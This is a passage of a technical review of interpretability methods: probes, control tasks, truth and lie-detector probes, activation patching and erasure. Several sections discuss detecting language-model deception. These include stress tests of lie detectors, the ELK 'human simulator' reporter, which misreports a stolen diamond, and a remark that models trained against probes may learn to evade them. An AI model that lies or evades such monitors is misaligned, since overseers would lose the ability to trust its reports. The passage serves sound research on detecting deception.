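The random PointNet beat the trained ResNet on every task, although the ResNet had about 250 times as many weights. The training task made surprisingly little difference. A network trained to tell protons from alpha particles in one detector was almost as good a basis for counting tracks in the other detector as a network trained on that counting task itself.

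Wheeler and colleagues report that random weights contributed more than training did in all 16 of their comparisons with linear probes. That count depends on their choice of score, macro-F1, which is low for a probe that always gives the same answer. On the boron task, the random ResNet beat constant guessing by 17 points of macro-F1 but by less than half a point of accuracy, so the probe got almost no information about the tracks from it. Training added about 11 points of accuracy, which was nearly all of the ResNet's gain in accuracy over constant guessing on this task.

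Random weights work best when the probe's label is a fairly simple function of the input. The physicists labelled the magnesium events by the length and energy of the tracks, and the largest values across all points probably preserve much of both. Jiang's contrast set excluded such easy clues by design. To find the top bracket, a network has to match opening and closing brackets, which may be why the target mattered so much more there. Without the random baseline, researchers could easily credit the target with information that the architecture supplied.

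### Comparing vision models

Researchers have trained vision models for many purposes, so we can compare the effects of objective, architecture and data on a larger scale. (Papers in this field usually say "objective" for the training target and loss together.) Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured the CKA between 64 vision models on 23 sets of images to find out whether two models that are relatively similar on one set are also relatively similar on another. For example, two models might organize pictures of raccoons in the same way, but not pictures of sunflowers.

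The comparisons carried over best among self-supervised models, which learn from images without human labels, for example by matching different views of the same picture. They were less reliable for models trained to classify images or match them with text. Architecture and size did not appear to be major factors. This is evidence that the objective matters for hidden layers, but only for how stable their similarities are, not for what they represent. As Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge, developers also tend to choose certain objectives, architectures and data sets together, so comparing existing models can't fully separate their effects.

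*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) examines universality, or how far a model's representations recur in other models, using more closely matched groups. One group consists of 25 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained on a different visual task. Another consists of seven image–text models with the same architecture and objective, trained on different collections of images. Neither the choice of training data nor a much larger set of images made much difference. The objective may have had a slight effect in some groups, but no single factor explained universality.

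The two studies don't contradict each other. Networks trained on different tasks may represent much of the same information but differ in ways that appear only on some images. We also can't infer from two networks' broad similarity whether both represent a particular property. The depth-trained and top-bracket networks might look alike on many inputs, but the difference between them would still matter to anyone who needed to know which bracket was on top.

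The effect of the training objective can also depend on the architecture. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compares artificial networks with the part of the primate brain that recognizes objects. A convolutional ResNet came to resemble the brain in much the same way under each objective. A small vision transformer, whose architecture builds in fewer assumptions about images, took longer to reach the same level and benefited more from a self-supervised objective. Changing the target only in convolutional networks could therefore underestimate how much it matters in a transformer.

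## What does a successful probe show?

Jiang had to build special test strings for the bracket networks because counting brackets was often enough to get the answer. Most probing studies face a similar problem. High accuracy can come from the probe, the input text, the architecture or a quirk of the labels, and each explanation needs its own control.

### Training a linear probe

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) follows the usual procedure. Mehrafarin and Konstas recorded activations while a language model reasoned through a question, then pasted each activation into a second run in which the model had to answer at once. They labeled an activation 1 if the second run gave the right answer and 0 otherwise. They trained the probe, a single linear layer, on these labels with log loss plus a penalty on large weights.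 Activations from the same piece of reasoning resemble each other, so a probe could do well by recognizing a question it had trained on. To prevent this, they split the questions into five groups and tested each group with a probe trained on the other four.

In one of their models, only 17% of activations had the label 1, so a probe that always predicted 0 would have been 83% accurate. They therefore report the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random activation labeled 1 above a random activation labeled 0. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Their probes averaged 0.84 on this model.

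Like any output trained under log loss, the probe's output is best when it equals the probability of the label given the activation. This probability depends on how researchers assemble the training set. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained on equal numbers of both labels, so an output of 0.5 from an ideal probe would correspond to a probability of about 17% in the original data.

A truth probe estimates whether the people who built its training set would label a statement "true". It is named for this training target, not for anything researchers have established about the network.

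The probe's weights also may not show where the network stores the property. Suppose one entry of an activation is the label plus some noise, and another entry is the same noise alone. The best weights are 1 and −1, because subtracting the second entry removes the noise from the first. The second entry gets as much weight as the first, although by itself it contains no information about the label.

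### Probes that memorize

If an activation preserves which word the network has just read, a flexible probe can simply learn a list of words and their labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily this happens. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 possible tags. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with these tags, which the probe has to memorize. They then defined

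$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate at grammar, but the largest can also learn nearly any arbitrary list. A second task was to predict which word in a sentence another word depends on. On this task, a nonlinear probe did slightly better on the random control (93.0%) than on real grammar (92.3%).

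Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but the linear probe's selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorizes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task's random tags don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives each word only one tag, so a lookup table is the best possible solution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a control task on a network with random weights and found that accuracy fell substantially. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorize.

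Low selectivity shows that a probe could have reached a high score by memorizing, but not that it did. The 1,000-unit probe may well have relied on grammatical information. Still, a linear probe that scores equally well and memorizes less is better evidence that the information was in the representations.

### Answers in the text itself

A probe that hasn't memorized anything may still be detecting an obvious feature of the input. Probes for benchmark contamination are an example. A language model's test score is misleading if the test questions were in its training data, so researchers have tried training probes to separate texts the model has seen from texts it hasn't.

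*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) first tested how well a classifier could tell seen from unseen texts without any access to the model. The classifier was about 86% accurate on WikiMIA, a popular test set. WikiMIA's "seen" texts come from before the model's training cutoff and its "unseen" texts from after it, so they differ in topic and vocabulary. A probe could score well on WikiMIA by detecting which period a text is about, even if training on the text had left no trace in the model.

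A fairer test uses questions that developers divided at random before training. Braun used a model whose developers had inserted a random part of the PIQA question set into its training data, either 7 or 50 times. The text-only classifier was about 51% accurate on these questions, close to chance. Braun's probes found no contamination here either, although the model had trained on the inserted questions. One of four tests initially looked significant, at $p = 0.0075$, but it was for the version with only 7 repetitions, and $p$ rose to 0.0745 when Braun allowed for uncertainty in the baseline.

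Subtracting the text-only accuracy from the probe's accuracy is an unreliable correction. In Braun's simulations with no contamination, this method falsely indicated contamination 3% of the time when the text-only classifier used 96 features and 99% of the time when it used 1,200. With limited examples, the larger classifier was less accurate, which made the probe look better by comparison. Braun instead compared the probe's layer-by-layer accuracy curve with the corresponding curve for two groups of unseen texts.

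It also matters when researchers record the activation. Braun argues for recording it before the model reads the answer. Otherwise the probe could detect that the answer is easy for the model, and contamination is only one possible reason for that.

### Untrained networks

A text-only classifier can use only the features its designer thought of. Probing an untrained copy of the network is a broader check, because the copy processes the whole input with the same architecture. In the particle-detector experiments, a probe on a PointNet with random weights beat probes on trained ResNets. Wheeler and colleagues explain that a random network turns its input into many arbitrary nonlinear features. A linear probe with access to 512 of them may find a useful combination.

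If a probe does equally well on the trained and untrained networks, the property is still decodable from the trained one, but training may not have made it decodable.

Even if a probe for truth does much better on the trained network than on the random one, it may be tracking something else. Suppose true statements in the probe's training set are also more predictable than false ones. The random network has learned nothing about either property, so a probe on the trained network could easily beat the random baseline by tracking either one. To find out which one it tracks, we need to test it on examples in which the two differ.

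### The final answer or the next word

Researchers have used probes to find out when a language model settles on an answer. But just before the model writes its final answer, that answer is also the next thing it will write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated the two by giving a four-billion-weight Qwen model puzzles with several candidate answers. They recorded its activations just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate, and before it had named the right one. They then trained probes of the same form on these activations with two different targets.

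The probe for the candidate about to be mentioned was 96.6% accurate, compared with 23.4% for guessing among the wrong candidates. The probe for the model's final answer was 22.1% accurate, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

The probe's accuracy for the final answer rose from 18% sixteen tokens before the model wrote it to 86% one token before, then fell to 39% two tokens afterwards. This quick fall suggests that the probe picked up a signal for the next word rather than a decision taking shape, since a settled decision shouldn't fade so quickly.

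To test whether the probe for the final answer was just bad at finding it, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for that answer to each activation and retrained the probe. Accuracy was 97.5% with the signal at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, and 24.9% at a thirtieth, compared with 22.1% for the original activations. The probe could therefore detect quite weak signals of this form, though the model could have stored its answer in another form.

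The order reversed in a second experiment. A larger Qwen model reasoned about multiple-choice questions, and the probe could use all the activations up to that point. The probe beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points for the final answer, but by only 23 points for the next option mentioned. It could also predict the final answer before the model had mentioned any option. When the model was wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so the probe wasn't solving the questions itself. The model, task, positions and probe all differed between the two experiments, and Han and colleagues could not determine which difference caused the reversal.

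### The direct translator and the human simulator

Han and colleagues could find positions where the next word and the final answer differed. Finding cases where the truth differs from what people believe is much harder, because the labels usually come from people, who can label a statement as true only if they believe it.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a security camera will show after a given sequence of actions. If the actions include tampering with the camera, the predictor must account for the tampering to forecast the video correctly. Engineers add a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence.

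Two quite different reporters would fit these labels:

- The direct translator takes the predictor's own picture of the situation and translates it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

When people understand what happened, both reporters give the same answer, so they have identical losses. If a thief has taken the diamond and made the camera show it still in place, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. Labelling more cases that people understand wouldn't give the translator an advantage. If the labels contain any human mistakes, the simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them.

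We could try to rule out the simulator by rewarding reporters whose answers depend on the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation consistent with the video, so its answers would depend on the state without translating it.

This thought experiment doesn't show which reporter real training would produce. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that the translator is the more natural solution, since the predictor has already inferred what happened, but they argue that the labels don't guarantee that training will produce it.

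### Looking for truth without labels

A year later, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without human labels. They completed each yes-or-no question twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No", and trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. Since exactly one version is true, they used the loss

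$$\left(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term adds a penalty of 0.25 in that case. The total is zero only if one probability is 1 and the other is 0. To stop the probe from simply detecting the word "Yes", Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and did the same for "No".

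Across five language models and ten data sets, the method was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after the researchers adjusted for any bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This reduced the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

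The results were encouraging, but the loss doesn't mention truth. Any property that holds for exactly one version of each pair can bring it to zero. Suppose every question comes with a student's guess. Exactly one version agrees with the student, so a probe for "agrees with the student" could have a perfect loss. Farquhar and colleagues raised an objection of this kind in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) puts it, the method assumes that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is gone, the most prominent remaining difference is knowledge. This may have been roughly true of the data sets that Burns and colleagues used, but it need not be true of others. (The loss doesn't even determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". For their evaluation, they used whichever reading was more accurate.)

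Probes trained on labels can go wrong in a similar way. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that truth probes could pick up on negation. In a training set of sentences like "Paris is in France", a statement is true exactly when the city and country match. A probe that only detects the match would fit these labels perfectly but get "Paris is not in France" wrong. Later researchers added negated sentences to their training sets, which removes this coincidence but not others.

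### Truth, obedience and role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for further coincidences in eight published probes for truth, lying or deception. They had language models answer factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as true if it agreed with what the model consistently says as an assistant.

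In the first test, each answer came after the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. In the second, both the true and the false answer came after the character's prompt. A third test compared a true answer that broke the instructions with a false answer that followed them. The model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

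| What the probe learned to separate | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and dishonest replies, from answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
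| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes have similar results in the first column. In the last column, they all rank the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. Truth and obedience presumably went together in the probes' training data, because developers train chat models to be honest and honest answers usually do what the user asked.

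Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe, shown in the last row, on simple facts, including cases in which an instruction demanded the wrong answer, so its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. Its result with the characters is more impressive because the training data included no characters. But a probe that passes tests like these may still rely on a coincidence that nobody has tested for. On a newer Gemma model, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly when truth conflicted with obedience, with likelihood or with a character's private belief, yet scored only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt.

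Training a language model to score well on a probe can change what the score means, because the model may become more honest or learn to evade the probe.

### How truth probes transfer

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgments. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but none worked well on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its earlier answer to agree with the user (AUROC around 0.55).

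A single probe trained on all the data sets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on one kind of data fail to find it. The result shows that one direction can separate the labels in all the data sets, but that direction may not correspond to a single property, because a probe with thousands of weights could be adding up several narrower signals.

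In one data set used by Ying and colleagues, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They label the true statements as lies, because the user expects false ones. A probe that followed factual truth alone should score near 0 on this set, and one that followed the user's expectations should score near 1. The probes trained on ordinary statements scored close to 0.55, which fits neither. Von Klinski and colleagues would label the same statements the other way round, since they count a false answer as a lie even when the prompt asks for it. Two probes that matched their own labels perfectly could therefore both be called lie detectors and disagree about every statement in the set.

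*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tests probes, trained on small sets of true and false facts, on ten collections of deceptive behaviour. It concludes that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content.

The strictest way to separate truth from wording is to compare identical sentences. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, did this with part of the Liars' Bench benchmark in which a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. The denial is a lie if earlier tests showed that the model does know. The benchmark's standard probe scored an AUROC of 0.12 on these cases for the large Llama model. Flagging every reply that denied knowledge scored 0.916, because 125 of the 139 lies were denials. So even an excellent score on the full set wouldn't be evidence that a probe detects lies.

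Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." The Llama model gave this reply as a lie 78 times and honestly 112 times. Directions built from honest and deceptive role-play separated these lies from the honest replies no better than random directions. The researchers then built another direction by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same denial. This direction separated lies from honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

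This result is closer to evidence about what the model knows, but the wording of the questions could still matter, because a text classifier could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time. The detectors were also far from ready for practical use. When Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of honest answers in each data set triggered a false alarm, none of the six detectors they tested this way caught half the lies on any model.

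Some apparent failures of lie detectors may come from the tests. Researchers often test lie detectors on models trained to say something false, assuming the model still believes the truth. *Did you lie?* (2026) presents evidence that some of these models may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. If training has changed the model's belief, the model is mistaken rather than lying, and a probe that classifies its answer as honest is right, even though that result counts as an error in the test.

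## What do interventions add to a probe's result?

Even a perfect probe score does not show whether the network uses the information the probe detects. To find out, researchers change the activations while the network is running and see what happens to the output. Different ways of changing them support different claims.

### Ablation, patching, steering and erasure

The rent network estimates 1,100 euros for a flat of 60 square metres four kilometres out, and its hidden activation is (8, 1). Ablation deletes part of an activation, often by setting it to zero. If we set $h_2$ to zero, the estimate falls to 900 euros, so the output is sensitive to $h_2$. To ablate a direction instead of a unit, researchers subtract the activation's component along it:

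$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

Here $\hat w$ is a vector of length 1, usually a probe's weights after rescaling.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. A flat of the same size but only one kilometre out has the activation (11, 4) and a rent of 2,000 euros. If we copy its $h_2$ into the run for the first flat, the estimate becomes $100 \cdot 8 + 200 \cdot 4 + 100 = 1{,}700$ euros. The patch recovers 600 of the 900 euros that separate the two flats, and the other 300 pass through $h_1$. A patch that recovered all 900 euros would show that $h_2$ was sufficient to carry the difference, at least for these two flats.

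Steering adds a chosen vector to the activation. Adding 1 to $h_2$ raises every estimate by 200 euros, even for a flat twenty kilometres out, where $h_2$ is always zero without steering. Steering can therefore show that a direction influences the output, but may do so with activations the network never produces by itself.

None of these shows that a network needs a piece of information. Testing that requires erasure, which removes the information until a newly trained probe can't recover it. If the network then fails at its task, and deleting something else of similar size does little harm, we have evidence that the network needed the information.

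### Refitting the probe

Researchers often use a simple ablation to test whether a network depends on a property. They delete the probe's direction and measure the network's accuracy. If accuracy drops a lot, they conclude that the network depends on the property, and if accuracy hardly changes, they conclude that the network doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the property from the layer. *Refit the Probe* tests this assumption by training a new probe on the ablated activations.

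The new probes were about as accurate as the old ones. On the parity task (whether the string so far contains an odd or even number of ones), accuracy on a small Mamba network went from 98.7% to 98.8%. On a transformer trained to report bracket depth, it was 100% both times. Yet deleting the probe's direction had reduced the bracket networks' own accuracy by close to a third. The result was the same when Jiang deleted all the directions that a probe used to distinguish the possible answers.

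An example with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer stores the same yes-or-no value $y$ twice, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads only the first entry. Its direction is $(1, 0)$, and deleting it gives

$$h' = (y, y) - y\,(1, 0) = (0, y)$$

With the first entry set to zero, the old probe always receives a zero, but a new probe can read $y$ perfectly from the second entry. If the network's later layers read the first entry, its performance collapses even though $y$ is still in the layer. If they read the second, its answers don't change, even if those answers depend entirely on $y$. So we can't tell from either result whether the network needs $y$.

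The example works because the probe ignores one copy. A probe that gave both entries equal weight would have the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and deleting that would leave $(0, 0)$. Deleting a single direction can therefore remove all trace of $y$, but we have to train a new probe to find out whether it did.

Accuracy can also drop only slightly because activations vary little along the probe's direction, so deleting it barely changes them. In one pretrained Mamba model, activations on the parity task varied no more along that direction than along a random one, and deleting it lowered accuracy by 0.02%. The same model lost most of its accuracy when Jiang erased a larger part of the layer.

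### Erasing what a linear probe can read

To do this, Jiang trained a probe, deleted its direction, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe beat chance or the number of deleted directions reached a limit. Deleting many directions is harmful in itself, so Jiang also deleted equally many random ones. The results are relative losses:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy after deletion}}{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

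If guessing scores 50%, a relative loss of 0.71 lowers a network's score from 98% to about 64%. The table covers two pretrained models, Pythia with 160 million weights and Mamba with 130 million, after further training on each task. The limit was 256 of a layer's 768 directions.

| Task | Model | Probe before (%) | New probe after (%) | Loss, erased directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
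| Parity | Pythia | 98.1 | 53.8 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity | Mamba | 98.0 | 63.5 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Bracket depth | Pythia | 98.5 | 42.0 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Bracket depth | Mamba | 98.7 | 49.2 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

On parity, deleting a single direction had reduced these models' accuracy little or not at all, while erasure removed most of it. The bracket results are less clear, particularly for Pythia, because 256 directions are a third of the layer and deleting that many at random already does a lot of damage. Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance, so the erasure was incomplete, and Jiang treats the accuracy losses as a lower bound on the effect of full erasure. The losses also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

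The random directions match the erased ones in number but not necessarily in how much the activations vary along them. Part of the gap could therefore come from deleting more of the layer's activity in general. Jiang matched this variation in the single-direction tests, and the random directions did almost no harm.

A linear probe can miss information that a network still uses. Jiang deleted 23 directions from the last layer of a Mamba network, one of the small networks trained from scratch, after which a new linear probe was 51.4% accurate on parity. The network still solved the task as well as before. Since it computes its answer from that layer, the layer must still have contained the parity in a form that a linear probe can't read. Removing information that nonlinear probes can read is harder, and *Refit the Probe* cites work in which erasure that worked against one kind of nonlinear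 probe failed against another.

### Readable in one place, used in another

A property may also be easy to read from one part of a network but affect the output through another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count the black shapes in images containing one to ten of them. The network splits each image into tiles and keeps a vector for each tile, plus a summary vector from which it computes its answer.

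In one experiment, Huang and Chang gave a network one image with shape A and another with shapes A and B. They copied the middle-layer activation for A from the two-shape image into the run on the one-shape image. This changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, although A looked the same in both images. Yet a linear probe predicted the total count poorly from these middle-layer activations. In the final layers, the probe was over 90% accurate, but copying the activation no longer changed the answer.

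A probe could read the count from the summary vector with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching the vector changed the answer only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang's tentative explanation is that attention in the middle layers is still carrying information from the shapes to the summary vector, so a change to a shape can still affect the answer, while a change to the summary can still be overridden by new information. By the end, the summary vector has already received this information, and the count at the shapes' positions no longer matters. This seems plausible, but the poor probe scores in the middle layers may be partly due to lack of data, since the probes had 750 training images for activations of 768 numbers.

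Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, looked for a similar gap in a language model's estimate of how expert its conversation partner is. They had a Llama model with 70 billion weights play both sides of 28 conversations about planning a research project, then recorded activations just before each reply. The characters ranged from a high-school student to a professor and never stated their credentials. A probe for the partner's level was most accurate at layer 8 of 80 and close to chance by layer 40. At layer 8 its accuracy was 79%, compared with 25% for guessing and 32% for a classifier using only surface features of the text.

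They next took pairs of conversations that differed only in one participant's expertise and added the difference between their activations to one of the runs. On a scale where 0 means no effect on the last layer and 1 means the full difference, adding it at layer 8 had an effect of 0.01, at layer 36 an effect of 0.86, and from layer 40 an effect above 0.90. Random vectors of the same size produced no comparable rise.

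The size of this effect is hard to interpret because the researchers measured it with a probe on the last layer, where the partner's expertise was barely readable in new conversations. A measure that doesn't use a probe showed a difference in the same direction. Late patches replaced about a third of the five most likely next tokens, while patches at layer 8 replaced almost none.

However, late patches are more likely to change the output, whatever property they target. In the pretrained Mamba model, Jiang copied an activation at the second-to-last layer and recovered 97.5% of the difference between two runs on parity. The same patch at the last layer necessarily recovers 100%, since only the output remains to be computed. An early patch at one position leaves the rest of the conversation unchanged, so later layers can still extract the original partner's expertise from the other positions.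 Okamoto and Sarti's result is therefore good evidence that changing layer 8 at this position isn't enough to change the reply, but weaker evidence that the network doesn't use the information the probe finds there. They also tested only one model, on conversations written by a version of the same model.

### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

Ablation can fail to remove a property that the network uses. Patching can make the opposite error and suggest that the network uses a direction when it normally doesn't. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that replace only an activation's component along one direction $v$:

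$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + \big((h_A - h_B) \cdot v\big)\,v$$

Consider an activation with two entries. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, although later layers would respond if it changed. A true statement then gives $h_A = (1, 0)$ and a false one gives $h_B = (-1, 0)$. Now patch along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the two entries. The difference between the activations is $(2, 0)$, and its component along $v$ is $(1, 1)$, so

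$$h_{\text{patched}} = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second entry is now 1, and the output changes. This effect comes from the second entry, through what Makelov and colleagues call a "dormant parallel pathway", while the connection with truth comes from the first. One could therefore wrongly conclude that the network reads truth from $v$.

Patching the whole activation would expose the problem, because it would turn $h_B$ into $(1, 0)$, leaving the second entry at 0 and having no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in a language model that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to". Patching one direction in a layer strongly affected which name the model predicted, but patching the entire layer had no such effect. The direction lets researchers control the output, so it may still be useful for steering, but it doesn't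 show how the network normally chooses the name.

### "Value neurons" and "dopamine neurons"

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, argue that language models contain a small group of units that track reward. "Value neurons" predict whether the model will answer correctly, and "dopamine neurons" predict how much a paragraph of reasoning has changed the model's chances. Each neuron in this study is one entry of a layer's running vector and, unlike a value head's output, has no training target of its own.

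The researchers looked for value neurons by training a probe with one hidden layer to predict success from a model's activations. They ranked the activation entries by the size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe still predicted success about as well with less than 1% of the entries.

This could mean that the information is concentrated in those entries, or that the layer repeats it so often that many small sets of entries would be enough. A new probe trained on the other 99% could distinguish these explanations.

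The predictions were only modestly accurate. Just before the models began to answer, the average AUROC across four models and two benchmarks was 0.67, even with the best amount of pruning for each. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it predicted better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. At the end of the answer, the probes usually scored above 0.8, as we'd expect once the activations reflect the whole solution.

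The ablation results are more striking. Xu and colleagues took a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that normally scores 75.2% on MATH500 and tested it with 1% of the entries in a single layer set to zero. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| How the entries were chosen | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value probe | 37.0 | 13.6 | 29.4 | 1.2 |
| Next-token probe | 76.4 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 75.2 |
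| Wanda, a method for pruning networks | 74.8 | 48.2 | 67.0 | 73.4 |
| At random | 77.0 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 |

The model clearly depends on something in these entries to solve maths problems, though not necessarily on an estimate of its chances of success. A model that lost such an estimate might give up too early or fail to notice a mistake, but an accuracy of 1.2% looks more like a general breakdown. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes small sets of "keystone neurons" whose removal makes a Llama model fail several benchmarks at once. Random deletion had the same effect only when it removed almost 10% of all neurons. So a small set of units can be indispensable without having anything to do with value.

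Xu and colleagues tried to rule out a general breakdown by also testing questions that require only factual recall. Deleting the value neurons in layer 2 reduced accuracy on school maths from 93.0% to 52.8%, but changed accuracy on two sets of factual questions by less than four percentage points. This is some evidence against a general breakdown, but maths solutions are also much longer, which gives errors more chances to occur. If the deletion introduced an error in 2% of steps, only about 45% of forty-step solutions would remain free of new errors ($0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$), compared with 98% of one-step answers.

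Deleting the entries that the control, a next-token probe, relied on most didn't hurt the model. This is puzzling, because a language model's only task is to predict the next token. A probe's largest weights therefore seem to be a poor guide to which entries the model relies on, and the value neurons may matter for some reason other than the one they were selected for.

Xu and colleagues mention that the selected entries may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. When they deleted several kinds of outlier in layer 2, the most harmful deletion lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for value neurons. That makes overlap a less likely explanation for the damage in layer 2, but they didn't test layer 5, where the damage was greatest.

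They also say that probes trained on different samples of the model's answers might select different neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) similarly found that units said to predict false answers came from highly correlated clusters and were only moderately stable when the data were resampled. Xu and colleagues call their interventions "preliminary insights rather than conclusive causal evidence", but their conclusion says the experiments confirm a specific tie to reward.

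The evidence for dopamine neurons is weaker. Their probe's target is the change in the model's success rate over a paragraph, estimated by sampling continuations. If the rate rises from 50% to 90%, the target is 0.4. The researchers used only paragraphs with a change of more than 0.3. Across the layers of one model, the rank correlation between predicted and sampled changes averaged 0.28. Using the probe to choose among four possible next paragraphs still raised average accuracy on MATH500 to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random.

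To connect the two groups, Xu and colleagues deleted the top 20% of value neurons and found that the activity of one dopamine neuron changed much more than after random deletions. But deleting just 1% of value neurons had severely impaired a similar model, so we would expect deleting 20% to change many later activations.

They also trained a value probe on the Qwen base model, before any reinforcement learning on maths. About 44% of the top 1% of entries were also in the top 1% for a version trained by reinforcement learning, compared with about 1% expected by chance. So training to predict text may already produce activations that a probe can use to forecast success. The overlap doesn't prove that the shared entries represent value, because entries that were unusually active in the base model could remain so after further training.

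Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect value information in a language model. In one idealized form of reinforcement learning, the best policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau}$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of the current state, $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ there, and $\tau$ controls how random the policy is. They offer this as motivation, not proof. But the policy depends only on the difference between $Q$ and $V$, which leaves a free constant, as with a reward model's scores. A model could therefore choose well without containing $V$ itself.

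A better test would change the supposed value signal and look for behaviour that specifically depends on expected success. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* comes closer. It trained language models in a maze and extracted one vector from rewarded attempts and another from punished ones. Steering with the punishment vector on unrelated tasks made the models more uncertain and more likely to refuse, backtrack excessively and describe themselves negatively. The study concludes that the base models already contained an estimate of how well they were doing. But the punishment vector also lines up with negative emotions, so steering may make a model write as if discouraged without changing any estimate of its chances of success.

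## What do the features found by a sparse autoencoder mean?

Researchers have to choose a property to look for before they can train a probe. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are appealing in large part because they learn their dictionaries of features without that choice.

### What the loss rewards

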